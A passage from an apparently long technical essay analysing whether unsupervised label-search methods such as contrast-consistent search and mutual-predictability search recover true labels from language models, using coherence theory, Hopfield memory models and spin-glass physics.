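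Burns replied that the 20 directions might all sort statements into nearly the same two groups, in which case they would amount to one truth-like feature. This is the right way to count them for label search, because two directions that give the same labels define the same labelling. Directions at right angles can easily give the same labels. For example, if a thousand numbers carry the same signal with a little noise, each makes a good probe on its own.

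Roger's accuracy figures support Burns here. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was right about 92% of the time and the second about 91%. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they must agree on at least 83% of the answers, an overlap of at least 0.66. The two probes therefore give roughly the same labelling. When Roger restarted CCS from different random directions without the right-angle requirement, it also usually returned to a similar direction on the datasets where it worked well. A landscape with one dominant basin would produce this pattern.

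Other results in the same post are less encouraging. Untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, once golden labels were used to decide which end of the probe's output meant True. The loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe gets by answering 40% to everything. CCS therefore often found directions that were accurate but not consistent, which makes it doubtful that the consistency condition contributed much to their accuracy.

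The experiment also couldn't test the hypotheses where they matter most, because its questions came from standard benchmarks that people can answer, on which the truth and human opinion give almost the same labels. The remaining 17% of possible disagreement might come from noise or from a rival concept. Comparing the probes answer by answer would help to tell which.

### Coherence as description length

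Qiu and colleagues give the view a more mathematical form. In symbols, their coherence score is

$$\chi(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 p(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1}),$$

or simply $\log_2 p(s)$ if the order of the items makes no difference. An efficient code based on the model's predictions would need $-\chi(s)$ bits to store the labelling, rounded up. Maximising coherence therefore means finding the labelling with the shortest description. A hundred labels with no pattern take about 100 bits. If the labels follow a concept that the model already has, it takes a few bits to identify the concept and very few after that. (A separate theory, *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), instead looks for the coherent model closest to a given starting model.)

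This gives the "few labellings" view some support. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most $2^k$ labellings can have a coherence of $-k$ bits or higher. For example, no more than eight can score $-3$ or better, regardless of dataset size.

Mutual predictability has no such limit. Suppose a dataset consists of 100 pairs of statements of the form "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", and a model rules out matching labels within a pair but gives equal probability to every labelling that meets this constraint. Each label then follows from its partner, so all $2^{100}$ of these labellings have a perfect mutual predictability of 0, although each has a coherence of $-100$ bits. A real model would also use other items, but the more it relies on the partner, the less the score depends on any concept. The scalable variant of ICM happens to avoid this problem because it keeps linked items in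 the same fold and so never predicts a label from its partner.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues concerns a learner who has golden labels for a random sample of $m$ items and wants to label the rest. The learner picks the labelling with the highest accuracy on the sample minus a penalty for a long description:

$$r(s) = \sqrt{\frac{-2\log_2 \mathcal{P}(s) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

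Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a prior, which assigns each labelling a probability before the learner sees the sample, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If the prior comes from coherence, accuracy on the sample is within $r(s)$ of accuracy on the full dataset for all labellings at once.

Suppose $m = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 1\%$. A labelling with a 20-bit description can be at most 16 percentage points less accurate overall than on the sample. With a 200-bit description the limit is 45 points, which guarantees very little. With no golden labels, the formula divides by zero and there is no guarantee.

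Theorem 5.5 in the paper asks which prior is best. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the distribution that the true labellings come from. For very small $\delta$, the guaranteed accuracy is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{Q}}[\text{accuracy}] - \sqrt{\frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{m}} - \sqrt{\frac{2}{m\log_2(1/\delta)}}\,\big(H(\mathcal{Q}) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})\big).$$

$H(\mathcal{Q})$ is the entropy of $\mathcal{Q}$, and the KL divergence measures how far the prior is from $\mathcal{Q}$. (The published formula has the opposite sign on $H(\mathcal{Q})$, apparently by mistake, since the proof leads to the sign used here.) Only the KL term depends on the prior, so the guarantee is strongest when the prior is closest to $\mathcal{Q}$. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice.

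They acknowledge that this establishes little. Maximising a lower bound doesn't make a method the best, since the bound may be loose, and a method with the best worst case can still do worse than others on typical cases. They didn't compare coherence with other penalties.

The theorem also requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$ to be much larger than the description length, but the second term alone makes the guarantee vacuous unless $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is below $m/2$. If "much larger" means ten times larger, the learner needs more than 400 golden labels for the theorem to give any guarantee about a 20-bit labelling.

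Label search has none, so its justification has to come from elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretraining data plays the part of the golden labels, and for an ideal model this is just Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{labels} \mid \text{pretraining}) \propto p(\text{labels})\; p(\text{pretraining} \mid \text{labels}).$$

The most coherent labels are therefore the ones that best combine a short description with making the pretraining data probable. The paper's Conjecture 5.9 is that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as the learner's rule with golden labels, given the right number of unlabelled items. The conjecture rests on two approximations that the paper doesn't prove.

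Even if the conjecture is true, it may not lead to truth in the sense Burns wanted. Pretraining data consists mostly of what people have written, so the labels that best explain it could be the ones people would give, which is the rival feature from Burns's first hypothesis.

### The coherent-but-false objection

One objection is that a conspiracy theory can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues reply that coherence is always relative to a prior. A pretrained model has absorbed a vast number of facts, so most coherent falsehoods contradict something it has learned and start with a much lower score. They expect models that reason better to notice subtler contradictions. They also cite the moral defence of slavery, which eventually clashed with the idea of universal human rights. But that example depends on new ideas arriving from outside, and none enter a search over a fixed dataset with a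 fixed model. Qiu and colleagues say it remains open whether all this is enough to single out one labelling.

Their condition for success is that the truth has a shorter description than the average labelling drawn from the prior. A false labelling can still score better. Suppose the prior gives one false labelling a probability of 0.5, the true one 0.3, and twenty others 0.01 each. The average description length is 2.35 bits and the truth takes 1.74, so the condition holds, but the false labelling takes 1 bit and scores best.

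How much a prior helps against a false concept also depends on which score is used. Suppose two concepts have prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, each fixes every label without noise, and they disagree about many items. The first concept's labelling has a coherence of $\log_2 0.9 = -0.15$ bits, and the second's has $\log_2 0.1 = -3.32$ bits. In each case the whole score comes from the first disputed label, because it reveals the concept and makes all later labels certain. Mutual predictability leaves out the prior, and without noise both labellings score 0.

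The prior adds only a fixed lead of 3.17 bits to coherence. Now suppose there is some noise, so that the first concept, which is the truth, predicts each label with a probability of 95%, and the false concept does so with a probability of 96%. The table shows how far ahead the true labelling is in this toy model.

| Items | Lead of the truth in coherence (bits) | Lead of the truth in mutual predictability (bits) |
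|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.0 | −0.2 |
| 100 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| 1,000 | −11.9 | −15.1 |

The false labelling overtakes the truth in coherence at about 210 items. Even if the truth had been a million times more likely beforehand, the false labelling would catch up at about 1,320 items. The choice between the two scores therefore hardly matters for a search on a large dataset.

Ignoring the prior can be an advantage. Suppose the concept with weight 0.9 is a popular misconception and the truth has the other 0.1. In the noiseless case, coherence favours the misconception by 3.17 bits, while mutual predictability scores the two equally, so a trusted label could break the tie.

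The reply by Qiu and colleagues works much better if each false label conflicts with the model's knowledge. Suppose the model predicts true labels with a probability of 95% and false ones with 90%, even when it is given many other false labels. The true labelling then scores 0.078 bits per item higher, or 78 bits over 1,000 items, and the difference appears in both scores. So the false labels have to be harder for the pretrained model to predict, and a low probability for the false concept isn't enough.

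Whether training has this effect is partly an empirical question. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random and as frequent as the correct solutions, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every error that could have occurred. When all the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got about 49%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also split the probability about evenly.

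Frequency affected the models' preferences far more than truth did. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they preferred it in 90% of pairs. The one exception at equal frequency was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. In that case, the 86-million-parameter model gave 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

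These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and their training data was narrow. In ordinary text, a false rule of arithmetic would conflict with prices, dates and measurements everywhere. Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed substitution turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". The models showed no preference for the originals, probably because the swap left most of the connections between the altered facts intact. How strongly the prior disfavours a false concept may depend on how many such connections the concept breaks. Unlike a false rule of arithmetic, a mistaken moral view that most writers shared might break very few.

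## The view that many false labellings are equally self-consistent

If many features besides truth pass a test of consistency, there is no particular reason to expect a search for consistent labels to find the true ones. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) makes this case against contrast-consistent search (CCS). It proves that arbitrary features can achieve the best possible training loss, and reports experiments in which CCS and similar methods found features unrelated to truth.

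### A loss that any feature can satisfy

Take any rule $h$ that assigns 1 or 0 to every question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Now build a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability $h$ and the "No" version $1-h$. Its loss on each question is

$$(h + (1-h) - 1)^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The first term cancels for any $h$, and the second is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero. The loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, so the probe is optimal. Its answers are $h$, which proves the first theorem.

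A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If we replace both probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, with $1-p^+$ and $1-p^-$ for every question in any chosen set, the quantity $p^+ + p^- - 1$ changes sign, so its square stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss, which rewards probabilities near 1 as well as near 0, and the replacement doesn't change that either. It does reverse the probe's answers to the chosen questions, so any probe can be changed to give any labelling with the same loss.

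The CCS loss, viewed as an energy, is a sum of independent terms, one per question, and its landscape over labellings is completely flat.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a real CCS probe may be unable to express an arbitrary rule. This restriction is weak on small datasets, because a linear probe can usually fit almost any labelling if the activity is described by more than twice as many numbers as there are questions. Which labelling it learns then depends on salience, meaning what stands out in the activity.

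### Inserting a rival feature

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added rival features to ordinary datasets. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared CCS with two standard methods that ignore consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means sorts the data into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

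In the first experiment, the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. PCA, k-means and CCS had all done well without these words, but accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, when they were added. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by their last word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but a substantial number of its 50 probes identified the last word with 100% accuracy.

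A real dataset is unlikely to contain such a feature, so the second experiment used an opinion instead. Each prompt said, at random, either that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. The researchers point out that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, so it isn't clear that the methods had found anything like a representation of her beliefs.

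In the third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text, and half of the texts were about companies. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the text in question, but its worked examples showed her answering correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, while performing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

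The last test compared prompts on TruthfulQA without inserting a rival. The methods did poorly with a plain prompt. They did better when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret each question literally and research it carefully, whether or not the instruction was addressed to a fictional Professor Smith. A method that detects what a model knows shouldn't depend on such an instruction. The effect was less systematic in two smaller models.

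The exceptions also fit an explanation based on salience. When the researchers added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, PCA and k-means still did well on the topics, because the correct choice stood out more than the added word. A model trained to follow instructions was less affected by added text, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

These experiments show that a salient rival can displace the truth, but not how many such rivals an ordinary dataset contains, since the researchers put the clearest ones there themselves. Burns expected a model to have only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and check. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, though neither side has counted the features. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict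 text on the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

### An older objection to coherence

Philosophers have debated the same problem for beliefs. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson describes the "alternative systems objection" to this view. The objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be others that are just as coherent but contradict it. If coherence were enough, it would justify all of them.

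One definition of coherence in the article is very close to mutual predictability. The philosopher C. I. Lewis proposed in 1946 that a set of claims is coherent if each claim becomes more probable given all the others. One criticism is that this definition covers only the support for single claims, and ignores how well the rest of the set supports larger groups of claims. Mutual predictability also ignores support for groups, which is why every consistent labelling of the 100 pairs of statements scored perfectly.

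Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as observations. On this view, coherence can't justify beliefs from scratch, but it can strengthen beliefs that already have a little support. In label search, that initial support could come from a few trusted labels, or from a model's tendency to label true statements True without being shown any other labels.

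### Concepts as stored memories

A model of memory from physics shows how incompatible labellings can all be stable at once. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of simple units designed to recover a whole memory from a damaged copy. Each unit has two states, so a memory is a row of spins, like a labelling.

Let $\xi_i^k = \pm 1$ be the label that memory $k$ gives to item $i$. The interactions come directly from the memories:

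$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k\, \xi_i^k \xi_j^k,$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of memory $k$. Hopfield gave all memories the same strength. If a memory gives two items the same label, it pulls them towards agreement, and otherwise it pushes them apart. Apart from a constant, the energy is then

$$E = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_k c_k\, m_k^2,$$

where $m_k$ is the overlap between the current labelling and memory $k$. A labelling has low energy if it overlaps strongly with a strong memory. Because the overlap is squared, reversing a memory gives the same energy.

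In label search, we can treat each concept that a language model might use to sort the items as a memory, and the concept's salience as the memory's strength. Truth is one such concept, and others might be what most people believe, what a political group believes, or whether a statement sounds confident. Nobody seems to have tested whether a language model's predictions have this form, so the conclusions drawn from it here are theoretical derivations.

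Hopfield ran simulations with 30 units and five random memories. Each unit, in random order, took whichever state its interactions favoured. From random starts, about 85% of runs ended in a memory or its reversal, 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% very close to a memory. The likelihood of being reached varied by a factor of 20 across the five memories and their reversals. The memories all had the same strength, so even equally salient rival labellings can have very different chances of being found.

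### Majority votes between concepts

Storing concepts also creates stable labellings that nobody stored. For example, labelling every item by majority vote among three unrelated concepts produces a mixture that agrees with each concept on 75% of the items, an overlap of 0.5. If the concepts each have a strength of 1, this mixture is metastable even though its energy is $-0.375$ per item, compared with $-0.5$ for a single concept.

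According to *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013), mixtures of an even number of memories are unstable in Hopfield's model because the votes tie on many items. With two memories, they tie on half the items. A dataset with only two salient concepts therefore has no stable compromise between them.

As the number of concepts grows, mixtures soon outnumber the concepts and their reversals. Each concept in a mixture of three can be normal or reversed, so by the formula in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), ten concepts have 960 such mixtures, compared with 20 concepts and reversals. Larger odd numbers of concepts can also mix. *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit* puts the total number of spurious states on the order of $3^p$ for $p$ memories, or about 59,000 for ten. A mixture's energy rises towards $-1/\pi$, or about $-0.32$ per item, as more memories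 are added to it.

For decades, the evidence for most of these states came from simulations and non-rigorous calculations. Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, proved that a large class of mixtures is stable if the number of memories grows no faster than a small multiple of $N/\ln N$. She conjectures that, in this range, the class contains every stable state.

In a large dataset, a majority vote among three unrelated concepts is stable even if their strengths differ, as long as none is stronger than the other two combined. Suppose that truth, popular opinion and confident tone are unrelated and have strengths of 1, 1.2 and 1.1. A search could then settle on their majority vote, which has 75% accuracy. The errors would be exactly the items on which popular opinion and confident tone both oppose the truth, though on a benchmark they would look random. A model trained on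 these labels could learn to repeat the errors.

### Too many concepts

The number of concepts matters even if none is especially strong. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, analysed how a network behaves as the number of random, equally strong memories grows in proportion to the number of units. The important quantity is the load, which here means the number of concepts per item.

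| Load | Concepts for 1,000 items | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.03 | Up to 30 | Concepts are ground states, and mixtures of three can be metastable |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | 30 to 51 | Concepts are still ground states, but these mixtures are gone |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | 51 to 138 | Concepts are only metastable, and labellings unrelated to any single concept score better |
| Above 0.138 | More than 138 | No stable labelling stays close to a concept |

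The upper limit comes from interference between concepts. Suppose the labels match one concept exactly. That concept supports each label with a strength of 1, while the other concepts add a random push in one direction or the other, with a typical size of $\sqrt{\text{load}}$, or 0.37 at the upper limit. This push alone would change only about 0.4% of the labels, but each change weakens the support for the remaining labels and causes more of them to change. Just below the limit, the process stops at 1.5% errors, but above it, the errors keep spreading until hardly anything of the concept is left.

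The lower limit matters more for whether the truth scores best. Between the two limits, every concept is still a stable labelling, but the best-scoring labellings overlap slightly with very many concepts and strongly with none. The formulas of Amit and colleagues give these labellings an energy of about $-0.61$ per item at the upper limit, compared with $-0.50$ for a concept. A false labelling can therefore score better than the truth without closely matching any other concept, because its many slight overlaps add up. The researchers expected a more exact calculation to raise both limits a little.

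More data helps. If a language model had 1,000 equally strong concepts that applied to a dataset, it would take about 7,200 items for each concept to be stable and about 19,600 for them to be ground states. Real concepts vary in strength, and weak ones interfere much less, since a concept of half the strength adds only a quarter as much to the variance of the random push. Concepts are also often related to one another, which the calculation ignores, so we can't use these limits to predict how many items a real search needs. They do suggest that the 128-item runs by Wen and colleagues would be fairly easy to overload, since about seven equally strong concepts would pass the lower limit.

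### A rival that is slightly more salient

More data doesn't help against a single strong rival. Take 100 items and two unrelated concepts, truth with strength $a = 1$ and a rival with strength $b = 1.2$. Let $m$ be a labelling's overlap with truth and $q$ its overlap with the rival, so that

$$E = -\frac{N}{2}\left(a m^2 + b q^2\right).$$

The true labelling has $m = 1$, $q = 0$ and an energy of $-50$. The rival's energy is $-60$. The two agree on 50 items and disagree on the other 50, so a search has to change 50 labels to get from the truth to the rival. The energy rises to about $-27$ after 23 changes and then falls. The barrier is about 23 for a search leaving the truth and 33 for one leaving the rival, and both barriers grow in proportion to the number of items.

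Now start from random labels and visit the items in random order, giving each one the label that lowers the energy. The local field on item $i$ is approximately

$$h_i = a m\, t_i + b q\, r_i,$$

where $t_i$ is its true label and $r_i$ the rival's. If $a|m|$ is larger than $b|q|$, the truth term determines the sign of the field on every item. Each visited item then moves towards the truth, or towards its reversal if $m$ is negative. This increases $|m|$ and reduces $|q|$, so the search keeps going in the same direction. If $b|q|$ is larger, the same thing happens with the rival.

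The outcome depends on which concept the random start happens to favour. In a large dataset, $m$ and $q$ start out as independent, normally distributed random numbers of the same typical size. The probability of ending on the truth or its reversal is therefore

$$P\left(|q| < \tfrac{a}{b}|m|\right) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b} \approx 44\%.$$

With only 100 items, near-ties are common and can shift this figure by a few percentage points. A quick, careless search therefore finds the truth or its reversal almost half the time, even though the rival always scores better. If the rival were twice as strong as the truth, the search would still find the truth or its reversal 30% of the time.

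Searching more thoroughly makes this worse. According to *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), the size of a basin depends partly on the update rule, which makes a large difference here. Suppose the search always makes the single change that lowers the energy most. It first settles all the items on which the two concepts agree, or all those on which they disagree, whichever group has the stronger field. The field then steadily pushes the remaining items towards the rival, because the rival is the stronger concept. To overcome this push, the random starting labels on those items must favour the truth by a fairly large margin. The table shows how often different searches end on the truth or its reversal in this toy model. The figures for random order are for large datasets, and those for the best single change are for 100 items.

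| Search | Rival is stronger (1.2 to 1) | Truth is stronger (1.2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, one run | 44% | 56% |
| Best single change each time, one run | 12% | 88% |
| Random order, best-scoring of ten runs | 0.03% | 99.97% |
| Exhaustive search | 0% | 100% |

With 1,000 items, a search that always makes the best single change would find the truth in only about one run in a thousand when the rival is stronger. Slow annealing has the same problem. As the temperature falls in a large dataset, the labels begin to align with the rival at $T = 1.2$. They could begin to align with the truth only at $T = 1$, when they already follow the rival.

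So a better optimiser finds the truth less often when a false concept is more salient, and more often when the truth is more salient. A developer can't tell which case applies from a rising score alone. It would be safer to keep the different results of several quick runs than to keep only the best-scoring one. In this example, ten runs have a 99.7% chance of reaching the truth or its reversal at least once, and the developer then only has to choose among a few candidates.

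The example assumes that truth and the rival are unrelated, but the rival that Burns worried about, human opinion, is usually right. Let $c$ be the overlap between truth and the rival. When every label is correct, the field on a disputed item, where the two disagree, supports the true label with strength $a - bc$. If $bc$ is larger than $a$, the disputed labels flip, so the truth isn't metastable. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.2$, this happens once the two concepts agree on more than about 92% of the items. A search that started with every label correct would then replace the true labels on the disputed items with what people believe. Repeated quick runs wouldn't help, because the truth would no longer have its own basin.

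### What mutual predictability adds

Wen and colleagues acknowledge this objection, writing that methods such as CCS often can't find knowledge because many other prominent features are also logically consistent. They write that ICM addresses this by adding mutual predictability. Unlike the CCS loss, mutual predictability makes labels on different items depend on one another, so the landscape is no longer flat.

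In the two-concept example, the formula for the pairwise model at a temperature of 1 gives a typical random labelling of the 100 items a mutual predictability of about $-70$ nats, compared with $-13.2$ for the true labelling and $-9.1$ for the rival. Mutual predictability therefore clearly separates both concepts from arbitrary labels, which the CCS loss can't do. But it still ranks the rival above the true labelling, because the rival is more salient.

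It also probably wouldn't exclude the rivals that Farquhar and colleagues inserted. A language model that sees many examples in which "Banana" goes with True and "Shed" with False can easily guess the next label. Labels that match Alice's stated opinions are just as easy to guess. These labels aren't arbitrary to the model, since the text of every prompt reveals them.

Wen and colleagues tested the role of salience with a task they expected to be impossible. They had a model generate pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. In the memory model, this could mean that another concept, such as ordinary poetic quality, scored higher. But "mentions the sun" is a very simple rule, and labels that follow it might be highly predictable from one another.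 In that case, the search may have failed to find them. Comparing the score of the sun labels with that of the labels ICM found would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers report only accuracy.

On ordinary benchmarks, ICM did much better than CCS. The figures below are from the same researchers, who gave CCS the advantage of the model's best layer and the better of the two orientations.

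| Task | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (comparing chatbot responses) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

This comparison doesn't isolate mutual predictability, because CCS fits a simple probe to a model's internal activity, while ICM uses the entire model to predict labels and then fine-tunes it on the result. The TruthfulQA figure is still encouraging, because that benchmark was designed around false beliefs that many people share. If popular belief had been the more salient concept, a search that maximises mutual predictability should have followed it. At least for the 70-billion-parameter model in this test, truth, or something close to it, seems to have been more salient. Experiments from 2026 that deliberately included salient rival concepts had less encouraging results.

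Another result on TruthfulQA shows that the memory model is incomplete. Wen and colleagues started ICM with eight labels that were all wrong. In the memory model, a labelling and its reversal are equally good, so this start should often lead to the complete reversal and an accuracy near zero. Accuracy fell only moderately, so something must have favoured the correct orientation. It could have been the constraint that two different answers can't both be True, which a reversed labelling often breaks, or the language model's own tendency to label true statements True. That tendency would be a form of the initial support that coherentists ask for, and it would help against the reversal of the truth. But it might favour a popular misconception, since a model trained on human text may also tend to label the misconception True.

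## The view that the search itself gets trapped

A search can fail even when the true labelling scores best, because it may stop at a worse labelling that no single change improves. Physicists know this problem well from spin glasses, whose interactions conflict in so many ways that a cooled sample almost never reaches its lowest energy.

### A model made of conflicts

The standard model of such a system is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, named after the two physicists who introduced it in 1975. Every pair of items has a constraint whose weight $J_{ij}$ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

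$$E = -\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the typical field on each item the same size as the dataset grows. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so half of all triangles are frustrated. With 256 items and constraints of equal strength, the best labelling satisfies only about 55% of the 32,640 constraints, compared with 50% for random labels. The memory model of the previous section becomes this one when it stores so many concepts that none stands out.

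A search that changes one label at a time can get trapped in a labelling where every label is stable, meaning that each agrees with the field from all the others. In a random labelling, each label has a 50% chance of being stable. If these chances were independent, the expected number of fully stable labellings would be $2^N \times 2^{-N} = 1$. They aren't quite independent, because a satisfied constraint supports the labels at both of its ends. The effect is tiny for any one pair, but there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and together they raise the expected number to roughly $e^{0.199N}$.

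Several groups of physicists calculated this growth rate around 1980. Newman and Stein, in *Metastable States in Spin Glasses and Disordered Ferromagnets*, credit it to Tanaka and Edwards, to Bray and Moore, and to De Dominicis and colleagues. Addario-Berry, Devroye and colleagues later proved it in *Local optima of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (2017). For 256 items, it gives about $10^{22}$ metastable states. Only about one in $10^{55}$ of the $2^{256}$ labellings is metastable, but a search that only accepts improvements must end in one of them. For 128 items, the size of the ICM runs described earlier, it gives about $10^{11}$ metastable states.

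Most of these traps are clearly worse than the best labelling. Addario-Berry and colleagues show that nearly all of them have an energy close to $-0.506$ per item, compared with about $-0.763$ for the best labelling, or ground state.

### Why the number of traps is a poor guide

A large number of traps doesn't by itself make a problem hard. In a chain of 300 items, for example, each item might have constraints only with its neighbours, with weights that vary at random. A chain has no loops, so its constraints don't conflict. Fixing the first label and working along the chain finds the best labelling, which satisfies every constraint. But about a third of the constraints are weaker than both of their neighbours. If such a constraint is broken, changing the label at either end would repair it only by breaking a stronger one. Each of these roughly 100 constraints can therefore be broken or satisfied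 independently, which gives about $2^{100}$ metastable states.

These traps are shallow. A search can escape by briefly breaking one stronger constraint, and the energy this adds does not depend on the length of the chain. *A Landscape Analysis of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* makes a similar distinction for harder models, between high-energy traps that slight random perturbations eliminate and deep traps that survive them.

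Changing several labels at once also removes some traps, and ICM's repair routine changes pairs of labels this way. However, for models where only nearby spins interact, Newman and Stein prove that the number of traps still grows exponentially even if the search can change any fixed number of labels at a time. They also prove that almost every pair of these traps has an overlap of zero. Two searches from unrelated random starts would therefore return labellings that agree no more often than expected by chance.

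Even in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, some algorithms get very close to the best score. Liu and Kunisky (2025) compare several in *Empirical universality and non-universality of local dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. Greedy search, which always makes the best single change, appears to get stuck well short of the optimum. A more complicated message-passing algorithm by Andrea Montanari can reach, say, 99.9% of the ground-state energy with high probability. "Reluctant" search always makes the change that improves the score by the smallest amount, which gives it time to explore, and there is evidence that it may do as well as Montanari's algorithm.

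So random pairwise conflicts don't prevent a search from getting a nearly perfect score. Such a score may still not determine the labels, because very different labellings can have almost equal scores.

### The dispute over how many states there are

Physicists have argued for more than 40 years about how many "pure states" a cold spin glass has. A pure state is a group of similar configurations that the system keeps moving among without leaving.

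The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has very many pure states. Giorgio Parisi worked this out with non-rigorous methods, and mathematicians later confirmed his theory. In real magnets, spins interact mainly with nearby spins, and some physicists expect Parisi's picture to hold there too. Daniel Fisher and David Huse, and separately Alan Bray and Michael Moore, proposed instead that these magnets have only one pure state and its complete reversal. In their "droplet" picture, other configurations differ from these two by flipped regions, and larger regions typically take more energy to flip.

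In the picture with a single pair of states, the overlap between two independent copies of the same system should take one value or its negative. In the picture with many states, values in between should also occur, including some near zero. Wang (2026) reports in *Chaos picture of spin glasses* that, to his knowledge, every simulation with periodic boundaries has found overlaps near zero. He considers the evidence for many states compelling, but simulations cover only limited sizes.

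Wang also proposes a way to reconcile the two sides. As the system cools, its valleys split into smaller ones, and the valley with the most weight keeps changing. A simulation run during one of these changes will find both the old and the new dominant valley, even if a single pair usually dominates. A unique pair of ground states at zero temperature would then be compatible with many pure states at higher temperatures.

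Proofs have so far ruled out some possibilities but haven't settled how many ground states there are. Newman and Stein (2026), in *Absence of σ-criticality in Short-Range Spin Glasses*, proved that changing a single interaction can't make a ground state less stable throughout an infinite system. If it could, there would have to be more than one pair of ground states, so the proof rules out one way that many could arise.

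For label search, the answer to this dispute affects how much outside information is needed. If all the low-energy labellings were close to one labelling or its reversal, a single trusted label might be enough to choose between them, but many unrelated low-energy labellings would require more. The answer matters less for whether a search gets trapped, since both pictures allow a rough landscape with many traps. A review, *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024), concludes that the controversy has no real consequence for how spin glasses evolve on the scales that experiments can reach. Any label in a language model's prompt can affect the prediction for any other item, so the prompt has no fixed grid of neighbours. In that respect it is closer to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, where the answer is known.

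### Hiding a true labelling in the model

Ordinary spin glasses have no true labelling, so they can't show whether a search would find one. Planted models are a closer match to label search. In these models, a researcher first chooses a hidden labelling and then generates the interactions from it, with some errors.

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, illustrate this with a card game. Each of $N$ people gets a card marked $+1$ or $-1$. Someone then asks randomly chosen pairs whether their cards match, and each answer is true with probability $\rho$. The task is to work out who has which card, up to a complete reversal. Let $J_{ij}$ be $+1$ for the answer "same" and $-1$ for "different". By Bayes' rule,

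$$P(s \mid J) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^* \sum_{(i,j)} J_{ij} s_i s_j\Big), \qquad \beta^* = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

This is the Gibbs distribution of a spin glass at temperature $1/\beta^*$, so physicists could use what they already knew about spin glasses to solve the game. If each person is compared with $c$ others on average, recovering the cards better than chance is possible only when

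$$c\,(2\rho-1)^2 > 1 .$$

If answers are 75% reliable, the average person has to be compared with more than 4 others. At 60% reliability, this threshold rises to 25. Below the threshold, even unlimited computing power doesn't help in a large group. Above it, an efficient algorithm called belief propagation succeeds by passing estimates between people who have been compared until the estimates settle.

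The same thing happens when the task is to find two equal groups in a network from its links alone, as Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011) showed in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*. Suppose two members of the same group are linked with probability $c_{\text{in}}/N$, and members of different groups with probability $c_{\text{out}}/N$. The groups are detectable if

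$$|c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}| > 2\sqrt{c},$$

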